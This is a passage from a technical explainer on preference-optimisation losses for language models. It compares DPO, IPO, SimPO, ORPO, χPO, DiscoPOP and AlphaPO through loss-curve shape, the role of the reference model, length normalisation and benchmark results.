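where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the optimum for a single round with beta divided by $T$, so ten rounds at a beta of 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01. Real training doesn't reach the optimum between syncs, especially if it syncs at every step, but the direction should be the same. Liu and colleagues kept beta fixed for each loss, so their experiments don't show whether a smaller beta with a fixed reference would have worked as well.

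Zhang and Zhang also measured the effect of syncing on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Fixed reference | Sync every 160 updates | Sync every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGPO (their method) | 33.0 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| AGRO (a related method) | 41.5 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.5 |

Syncing the reference model brought large gains for GGPO and smaller ones for AGRO, even though it happened after the update and far less often than in the humanline method. GRPO didn't benefit, but it used the synced model only in the KL penalty and computed the clipping ratio with the model that had sampled the answers. A newer reference therefore helps most when the main training signal depends on it, as in DPO and KTO.

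The same experiments bear on the claim about sampling 64 times less often. When Zhang and Zhang synced the sampling model with the policy only every 64 updates, ordinary GRPO did about as well as with a sync every eight. Its score fell only when they synced every 128 updates, from 42.6% to 39.0%. How stale the data can be before GRPO does worse evidently varies between setups, and the humanline changes are useful only where ordinary clipping fails.

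As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the Llama experiments. Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online and humanline training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a related technique, which masks tokens whose ratios fall outside a two-sided range and drops answers from policy versions that are too old. The model's developers say they use these measures to keep training stable.

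## Convexity and tails: how the loss treats easy and wrong pairs

Every loss in the family that Tang and colleagues described applies a curve $f$ to a single input, the scaled margin $u = \beta m$. A pair with a large positive $u$ is easy, because the policy already favours the chosen answer by much more than the reference model does. A large negative $u$ means that the policy has moved far in the wrong direction on that pair. The shape of the curve determines how hard training pushes on each kind of pair, so it might explain, without any theory of human psychology, why some losses work better than others.

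### Convexity, tails and properness

A curve is convex if its slope never decreases from left to right. The logistic loss is convex, with a slope that rises from nearly −1 for badly wrong pairs to nearly 0 for easy ones. The sigmoid loss, $1 - \sigma(u)$, is not convex, because it is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Only a non-convex loss can push less on badly wrong pairs than on slightly wrong ones. Even when a loss is convex in the margin $u$, the whole training problem is not, because the margin depends on the network's parameters in a complicated way. So none of these losses has the usual guarantee of a convex problem, that every local minimum is global.

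The tails are the two ends of the loss curve. For easy pairs, on the right, the logistic loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, the hinge loss goes flat, and the squared loss turns upward. For wrong pairs, on the left, the sigmoid loss levels off, the logistic loss approaches a straight line, the hinge loss follows one, and the squared loss climbs more and more steeply.

A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimises it on average. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer $a$ and a model predicts a share $q$. The average log loss is $-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the true share. The plain error is $1-q$ when $a$ wins and $q$ when it loses, so its average is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. The plain error is therefore not proper, because predicting 100% gives a lower average loss than predicting the true 70%. With $q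 = \sigma(u)$, the log loss is DPO's loss and the plain error is the sigmoid loss.

### Preference learning as classification

Tang and colleagues treat preference learning as binary classification. The input is a pair of answers, the label is which answer was preferred, and the prediction is the sign of the reward gap. Ideally, training would minimise the share of pairs with the wrong sign. But each pair's error is flat except for a jump where the gap is zero, so it has no useful gradient, and statisticians have long replaced it with sloped curves. DPO's curve comes from logistic regression, SLiC's from support vector machines and IPO's from linear regression. Tang and colleagues added the exponential loss, a squared loss that stays flat past its minimum, and the Savage loss, which is robust to outliers, all from older work on classification.

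The table shows $-f'(u)$, which measures how hard each curve pushes on the scaled margin. The push widens the margin when this value is positive and narrows it when negative.

| Curve | $f(u)$ | $u = -5$ | $u = -1$ | $u = 0$ | $u = 2$ | $u = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
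| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | 12 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0, 1-u)^2$ | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 148 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.013 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

The exponential loss is 148 times as steep for a pair at −5 as for a pair at zero, so a single wrong label can dominate an update. The logistic loss is twice as steep at −5 as at zero, and the Savage loss is about a twentieth as steep. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses. It stays between 0 and 1, and a convex function can be bounded on the whole real line only if it is constant.

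A smooth, convex loss that slopes downward at zero is lowest when the model ranks the majority's choice first, provided that the model can score every pair freely. Such losses therefore lead to the same ranking within each pair, but to different gaps between the two scores.

### When one answer always wins

Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The average loss on the pair is $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$, and its minimum is the scaled margin that training aims for:

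| Share preferring $a$ | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | No limit |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | No limit |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The logistic loss has a target margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. If $a$ always wins, any increase in the margin lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it in ever smaller steps. Raising beta slows this down, but the optimum still gives $b$ zero probability, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model was meant to be. For the same pair, the squared loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it. The hinge loss is zero from a margin of 1 upward, and its target is the same whether 60% or 99% of annotators agree, so the margin doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

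Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they worried that DPO could produce a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed source. It maximises this probability minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The probability can't exceed 1, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward is infinite when a win is certain, and so outweighs any KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains models with a method based on IPO, gives the same reason for preferring it to DPO.

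The resulting loss on a pair is

$$\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

which is the squared loss with $\beta = 2\tau$, apart from a constant factor. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the target margin is 5. Training then stops once it has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

A fixed target can, however, leave a pair ranked wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO measures its target from the reference model's own preference. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 nats, a policy that meets a target margin of 5 still favours that answer by 3, even though the loss on the pair is zero.

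How often the unlimited case arises in practice is debatable. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never unanimous, so they expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably well. But a dataset often has only one label for each pair. If the model is large enough to memorise the pairs, these labels are equivalent to unanimous preferences, even where a second annotator would have disagreed. Short training and the parameters shared by all pairs then limit the margin.

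### Tails and the strength of regularisation

Tang and colleagues argue that a loss's right tail determines how strongly it keeps the policy near the reference model. They repeated a toy example from the IPO paper, with three answers, a uniform reference model and data in which the better answer of each pair always won. With beta at 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses produced a policy that always gave the best answer. The hinge, squared and truncated squared losses kept the policy closer to uniform.

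The tail matters little at the start of training, when all margins are near zero. There, a smooth curve is close to its second-order expansion:

$$f(\beta m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 m^2$$

The term in $m$ widens the margin, and the term in $m^2$ pulls it back towards zero. Completing the square turns their sum into the squared loss with beta multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This factor is 1/2 for the logistic loss, so DPO with a beta of 0.1 initially behaves like the squared loss with a beta of 0.05. Both the expansion and the tails imply that the logistic loss needs a larger beta than the squared loss for the same regularisation.

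To test this, Tang and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabel a set of summaries, and used the same model to judge the results. They trained much smaller models with all six losses and many values of beta, and measured the win rate and the KL divergence from the starting policy every 2,000 steps. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The peak win rates were similar across the six losses and came at similar divergences, but the squared and truncated squared losses did best with a beta of about 1, and the others mostly with a beta of about 10.

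The exponential loss helps separate the effects of the tail and the curvature at zero. Its factor in the expansion is 1, as for the squared loss, but its right tail resembles that of the logistic loss. In the experiment, it regularised about as weakly as the logistic loss. The hinge loss, which has a flat tail and no curvature at zero, fell between these two and the squared loss. The tail therefore appears to matter more than the curvature at zero, although curvature may explain the difference between the hinge and squared losses.

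In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had a PaLM 2 model judge 2,000 summaries. All the curves did best with a beta between 0.1 and 1, and their peak results were again similar. The choice of beta mattered more than the choice of curve.

These results undermine any claim that one curve is best if the curves were compared only at a single shared beta, because such a comparison mostly measures which curve happens to get a suitable amount of regularisation. Tang and colleagues tested only summarisation with small models, so they can't rule out modest differences elsewhere. They saw a slightly higher peak for the exponential loss but thought it might not be statistically significant.

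### Choice theory and non-convex losses

All but one of these curves are convex, but *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they don't need to be. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a broader theory of human choice. Each answer has a utility, and the probability that a person picks one answer over another is $F(z)$, where $z$ is the gap between their utilities. $F$ can be any strictly increasing function for which $F(z) + F(-z)$, the probability that the person picks either answer, is at most 1. In the Bradley-Terry model this sum is always 1. When it is less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the person declines to choose, perhaps because the answers are too different to compare.

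Their main theorem states that any strictly monotone loss curve is compatible with any such $F$, because a proper loss always exists that connects the two. The proof constructs it. A proper loss for a yes-or-no event has two parts, a cost $\ell_1(q)$ if the event happens and a cost $\ell_0(q)$ if it doesn't. The curve and $F$ determine $\ell_0$. Properness then determines the other part, up to a constant:

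$$\ell_1'(q) = -\frac{1-q}{q}\, \ell_0'(q)$$

For DPO, $\ell_0(q)$ is $-\log(1-q)$, and the formula gives $\ell_1(q) = -\log q$, which completes the log loss. For the sigmoid loss, $\ell_0(q)$ is $q$, and the formula gives $\ell_1(q) = q - \log q$. If the true probability is $p$, the average loss is $q - p \log q$, which is lowest at $q = p$, as properness requires. The construction works even though the sigmoid loss isn't convex.

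The theorem supplies a proper loss for the curve, but the same example shows that training with the curve doesn't necessarily recover the true probabilities. Preference training applies one curve to every pair, whichever answer won, so only $\ell_0$ enters the loss. This makes no difference for DPO, whose $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are mirror images, but it matters for the sigmoid loss, whose curves are not. Like KTO, the sigmoid loss has no stopping point when annotators disagree, so the trained model implies that everyone prefers the majority's answer.

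Ethayarajh and colleagues use prospect theory to model how good or bad an outcome feels, and argue that losses with a similar shape should work better. Zhou and colleagues instead model how often people pick one option over another. Any strictly monotone curve fits any choice model of their kind, so the choice model can't be used to predict which of these curves will work better. The theorem does exclude IPO, because its squared curve turns upward. Zhou and colleagues regard that upturn as a known cause of trouble in classification, while Tang and colleagues regard it as a source of regularisation.

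Zhou and colleagues tested one family of non-convex curves in what they call a toy experiment. Each curve follows the exponential loss down to a threshold and then levels off, so the loss on wrong pairs never exceeds a ceiling. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps on UltraFeedback and compared it with one trained on the plain exponential loss. With ceilings of 3, 6 and 10, the non-convex version won 53.0%, 54.5% and 44.6% of comparisons, respectively. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, chance alone shifts such figures by about 1.8 points, before counting variation between training runs. The exponential loss is also a weak baseline because it penalizes wrong pairs so heavily. The experiment shows that a non-convex loss can train a model successfully, but it did not include a comparison with DPO.

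### Losses found by automated search

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to search for better loss curves. GPT-4 wrote a loss function as code, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with it, starting from a version that had already been through SFT. They scored the trained model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, and gave GPT-4 the score before it wrote the next function. They evaluated about 100 functions this way, all with the settings used for DPO.

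They named one of the discovered losses DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic and exponential losses:

$$f(u) = (1-s)\log(1+e^{-u}) + s\,e^{-u}, \qquad s = \sigma(u/0.05)$$

DiscoPOP blends a logistic loss, which dominates for wrong pairs, with an exponential loss, which dominates for easy ones. The exponential loss is higher near zero, and the blend switches between the two abruptly, which creates a bump in the curve. With the beta of 0.05 used in the search, the loss rises between margins of −2.37 and 1.44. Training starts at a margin of zero, so the first update on a pair pushes towards the rejected answer, about 1.6 times as hard as DPO pushes towards the chosen one. DiscoPOP therefore violates Tang and colleagues' condition that the curve slope downward at zero. The theorem in *DPO Unchained* doesn't cover it either, because the loss isn't monotone.

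A pair trained alone would settle at −2.37, on the wrong side. Most pairs escape because updates on other pairs carry them over the bump. On a film-review task, only 1.35% of training pairs ended up between the two turning points. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump may catch noisy pairs, since the two answers in these pairs differed by 0.98 in sentiment score on average, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. But similar answers tend to have small margins under any loss, so this doesn't show that the bump is useful. The bump can also do harm. With a beta of 0.01, the upward slope stretches from about −12 to 7, and the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews instead of positive ones. With a beta of 2.5 or more, training collapsed.

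The measured gains were small:

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| DPO, publicly released model | 7.810 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Best discovered loss on MT-Bench | 7.978 | 10.7 | 11.4 |

The two DPO models were trained with the same loss and recipe, but their MT-Bench scores differed by more than DiscoPOP's lead over the better one. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that luck partly determined which losses scored highest in the search. Lu and colleagues' main result is a rise from 11.2% to 13.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but each figure has a standard error of about one point. They also chose DiscoPOP from the discovered losses after seeing these results, which further biases the comparison in its favour.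 DiscoPOP's length-controlled lead over the released DPO model is less than 0.1 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat human-written summaries in 88.3% of comparisons and DiscoPOP did so in 87.6%.

Searching on a different task can reduce this kind of selection. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that tunes a loss on simulated robots and then transfers it to language models.

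### AlphaPO and the shape of the reward

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep the logistic curve and change the reward that goes into it. They start from SimPO, whose reward is beta times the average log-probability per token. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, AlphaPO's reward is

$$r = \beta\, \frac{1 - \bar p^{\,-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the reward becomes $\beta \log \bar p$, as in SimPO. At $\alpha = -1$ it is linear in $\bar p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it falls steeply as $\bar p$ approaches zero.

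Although the outer curve stays the same, the change affects easy and wrong pairs very differently. Gupta and colleagues give a toy example with one-token answers, whose log-probabilities are −1 and −2, and calculate the size of the gradient:

| $\alpha$ | −2 | 0 (SimPO) | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more likely | 0.11 | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.00000002 |
| Rejected answer more likely | 0.12 | 3.41 | 7.05 | 46.8 | 383 |

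A large positive $\alpha$ nearly stops training on pairs that the policy ranks correctly and greatly strengthens it on the others. A large negative $\alpha$ weakens training on both kinds of pair. In the experiments, a slightly positive $\alpha$ worked best. On Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 39.2% for DPO, 42.1% for SimPO and 45.4% for AlphaPO. On Gemma 2 9B, AlphaPO was slightly ahead of SimPO on the length-controlled win rate but not on the raw win rate. Gupta and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each model. SimPO is AlphaPO with $\alpha = 0$, so tuning $\alpha$ can only help on the benchmark used for tuning, and part of the gain may come from having more options to choose from.

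A later paper, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), did not confirm that IPO, the hinge loss or AlphaPO outperforms DPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, with five runs for each loss. On GSM8K, DPO scored 49.8%, the hinge loss 49.9% and IPO 52.4%, but IPO's lead was not statistically significant. AlphaPO scored 41.7% and SimPO 38.2%. AlphaPO's lead over SimPO matches Gupta and colleagues' result, but its scores had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Li used each method's published default settings, which probably hurt AlphaPO because the best $\alpha$ depends on the model. The comparison also covered mathematics rather than chat, and it did not include DiscoPOP.

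## The reference model and length normalisation

The curves in the previous section all take the scaled margin as their input. Other losses, such as SimPO and ORPO, change that input. They drop the reference model, scoring an answer by its probability under the policy alone, and average the answer's log-probability over its tokens. Because these two changes usually come together, a good result for such a loss doesn't show which one helped.

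### Why the margin doesn't limit KL divergence

RLHF's KL penalty averages over answers that the policy itself produces, so it covers everything the policy might write. DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each training pair, and only on the gap between their log-ratios. In the example from the first section, many different policies have the same loss:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Margin | KL divergence |
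|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.027 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.231 |

Policy B is more than eight times as far from the reference model as policy A, but the loss does not favour A. If B's extra probability went to a single answer that the reference model almost never writes, the KL divergence would be higher still, but the loss would stay the same.

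Beta limits how far the policy moves from the reference model only indirectly, through the margin at which the loss is lowest. When each pair has a single label, the logistic loss has no such margin, because it keeps falling as the margin grows.

### When DPO and RLHF share a solution

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta r$ be the gap between their true rewards. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives

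$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The assumption is that $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair, so that the optimal policy favours the answer people prefer. It fails if any pair has $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ at or below $-\Delta r/\beta$.

Suppose the reward gap is 1, so that 73% of people prefer the chosen answer, and beta is 0.1. RLHF then shifts $\delta$ by 10 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 15 nats, the optimal policy still favours it by 5. DPO can also stall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Any policy with $\delta$ between −15 and 0 favours the rejected answer, yet has a lower loss on this pair than the reference model. DPO's gradient weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 by the time $\delta$ reaches zero. If the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 50 nats, the weight would fall to 0.007 by the same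 point.

According to the theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds. This is too strong in both directions. If each pair has many labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of $\Delta r/\beta$, whatever the reference model prefers. DPO then has the same solution as RLHF, including any mistakes. If each pair has only one label, DPO's margin has no finite optimum, so the solutions differ even when the assumption holds. Even according to an appendix to the paper, the algebra behind DPO works without the assumption. The assumption determines whether the RLHF solution ranks the two answers as people do, and this dependence is as much a weakness of the RLHF objective as of DPO.

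Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a gap that small, the higher-reward answer would be preferred only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. Because $\Delta r/\beta$ was so small on average, the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher total probability. Length affects that share, because longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities.

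Their remedy adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards ranking each pair correctly. In the resulting loss, the scaled margin has to exceed an extra target. To test it, they made the reference model worse by training it to imitate the rejected answers from 20% of the data. DPO then had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%, compared with 27.6% for their method. With an undamaged reference model and the same judge, their method had 34.0%, so the worse reference model lowered its win rate too.

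Another of their tests weakens the explanation. They replaced every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero in the DPO loss, which removes the problem the theory identifies. This version reached only 23.9%, so the extra target must help for some other reason as well.

### A chi-squared penalty

A different proposal keeps the reference model but strengthens the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned reward and the real quality of its answers falls. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 22,000. Adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,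 which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, reduces the limit to about $1 + R/\beta$, or 11.

The resulting loss, χPO, differs from DPO by one term. If $q$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(q_w) - \beta\,\phi(q_l)\big), \qquad \phi(q) = q + \log q$$

with the input to $\sigma$ clipped to a fixed range. DPO has $\log q$ in place of $\phi(q)$. The extra $q$ matters mostly for answers that have become more likely. At $q = 20$, $\log q$ is 3 and $\phi(q)$ is 23, so χPO reaches a given margin with a much smaller rise in probability. For answers that have become much less likely, the extra term is close to zero and χPO behaves like DPO.

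Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers 5% of the time each, and a worthless answer otherwise. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other has 0. With ten training pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the data then can't show which of them is good. Suppose that the fitted reward favours the wrong one. With beta at 0.1, the policies are:

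| | Safe answer | Bad rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

If the fitted reward had favoured the good rare answer, the average reward would have been 0.97 for DPO and 0.62 for χPO. If it is equally likely to favour the good or the bad rare answer, both methods average about 0.5. In this example, the chi-squared penalty protects against a fitted reward that favours the bad answer, but it doesn't improve the average result.

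The general guarantee compares χPO with any other policy $\pi_c$. With $n$ training pairs and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, χPO's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\left[\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The number $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. If that policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, $C$ is 2, and if the reference model gives it once in a thousand tries, $C$ is 1,000. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the set, even if the comparison policy is well covered.

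The guarantee holds only if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards and both answers in each pair come from the reference model. OLMo 3's pairs of Qwen answers don't meet the second condition. The candidate policies must also include the optimum of the penalised objective, and their implicit reward gaps must be bounded. The best beta depends on $C$, which developers don't know. If they can't tune beta to $C$, the bound grows in proportion to $C$ instead of its square root. $C$ can also be very large for long answers. It is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so for a comparison policy 10 nats from the reference model it is at least 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$.

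They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over three training runs:

| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods did equally well at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO's advantage appeared with longer training or a very small beta. Because χPO adds a second penalty, it keeps the policy closer to the reference model than DPO does at the same beta. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that its best result is better than DPO's.

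*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a robust version that replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability of a label and the label itself. If the model gives a label a 1% chance and the label occurs, the squared loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. As a function of the input to $\sigma$, the squared loss is the bounded Savage loss from the previous section, so one wrong label can have only a limited effect. The guarantee still depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy, and the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when labels flip at random. The theory also covers a harder case, in which an unknown process replaces up to half of the labels. The other conditions still apply, such as sampling both answers from the reference model.

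### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) removes the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. With beta at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the gap between the two scores reaches the target when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's.

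DPO's loss can be written as $-\log\sigma(\beta\delta - \beta\delta_{\text{ref}})$, so it also has a target, $\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}$. This target varies from pair to pair and is negative when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. SimPO uses the same positive target for all pairs.

SimPO leaves the reference model out of its reward because a model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also credits SimPO with matching the reward to the likelihood used in generation. The match is only approximate, because sampling picks answers according to their total probability, not their average per token.

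ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a preference term to the imitation loss on the chosen answer:

$$-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so ORPO also normalises by length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out. If $p$ is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the input to $\sigma$ is 0.41. The weight $\lambda$ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments, so the imitation term dominates the loss.

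A Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO had a win rate of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO, with standard errors of about one point. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ORPO's length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's in all four settings, by 0.4 to 11.8 points.

### How length enters the score

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.05, and one answer has 100 tokens and the other 200.

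| | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-ratio | 5 | 10 |
| DPO score, with beta at 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Log-ratio per token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO scores the longer answer higher, even though the policy has changed both answers in the same way. The model gives the label a probability of 62% if the longer answer is the chosen one and 38% if it is the rejected one. With length-normalised scores, the probability is 50% in both cases.

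The bias reverses if training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05, because the longer answer then has the lower score. DPO therefore doesn't favour long answers by itself. But in many datasets the chosen answers tend to be longer, so a small rise in the probability of all tokens widens most margins, whether or not the model has learned anything about quality.

Dropping the reference model without normalising for length makes the effect of length much larger. At a typical log-probability of −1 per token, a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer start with scores of −100 and −200, so training has to close a gap of 100 nats before it can rank the longer one first. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token after training, and found 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard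 SimPO. Dividing by the reference model's probability, as DPO does, therefore removes only part of the length effect.

### Which part of SimPO matters

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's components one at a time, and also added them to DPO. They used two versions of Mistral-7B. They trained the first, which had already been through SFT on public data, on existing preference pairs. They trained the second, the released Instruct model, on pairs of its own answers. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

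| Loss | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO, no target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters more to SimPO than the target margin does. Models trained without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive passages. Part of the damage may come from the change of scale, because without dividing by response length, the scores are hundreds of times larger unless beta is lowered to match.

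On the SFT model, length normalisation alone brought DPO almost level with SimPO. The gain there seems to come from correcting for length, and removing the reference model added little. On the Instruct model, the same change made DPO five points worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because chosen answers were clearly longer than rejected ones in the SFT model's dataset but not in the Instruct model's. This explains why normalisation didn't help the Instruct model, but not why it made the results worse. A poorly matched beta could be the cause, because normalisation also changes the scale of DPO's scores.

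Raising SimPO's target margin steadily increased the share of held-out pairs it ranked correctly. The win rate rose at first and then fell, so ranking existing answers better didn't always lead to generating better ones.

### How much of the gain survives length control

Dubois and colleagues showed that model judges favour long answers, and the SimPO experiments hint at the same bias. On the Mistral Instruct model, a loss called Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which didn't correct for length, but that difference is within the margin of error. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, CPO scored 23.8% and SimPO 32.1%.

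SimPO's own lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points, changes with the correction:

| Starting model | SimPO's answer length relative to DPO's | Raw lead | Length-controlled lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | +26% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | +13% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better labels | −11% | 0.0 | 5.5 |

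In the three settings where SimPO-trained models wrote longer answers than DPO-trained ones, between 54% and 79% of SimPO's raw lead remained after correcting for length. In the last row, where a stronger reward model labelled the pairs, the two losses had the same raw win rate, and SimPO's advantage after the correction came entirely from its shorter answers.

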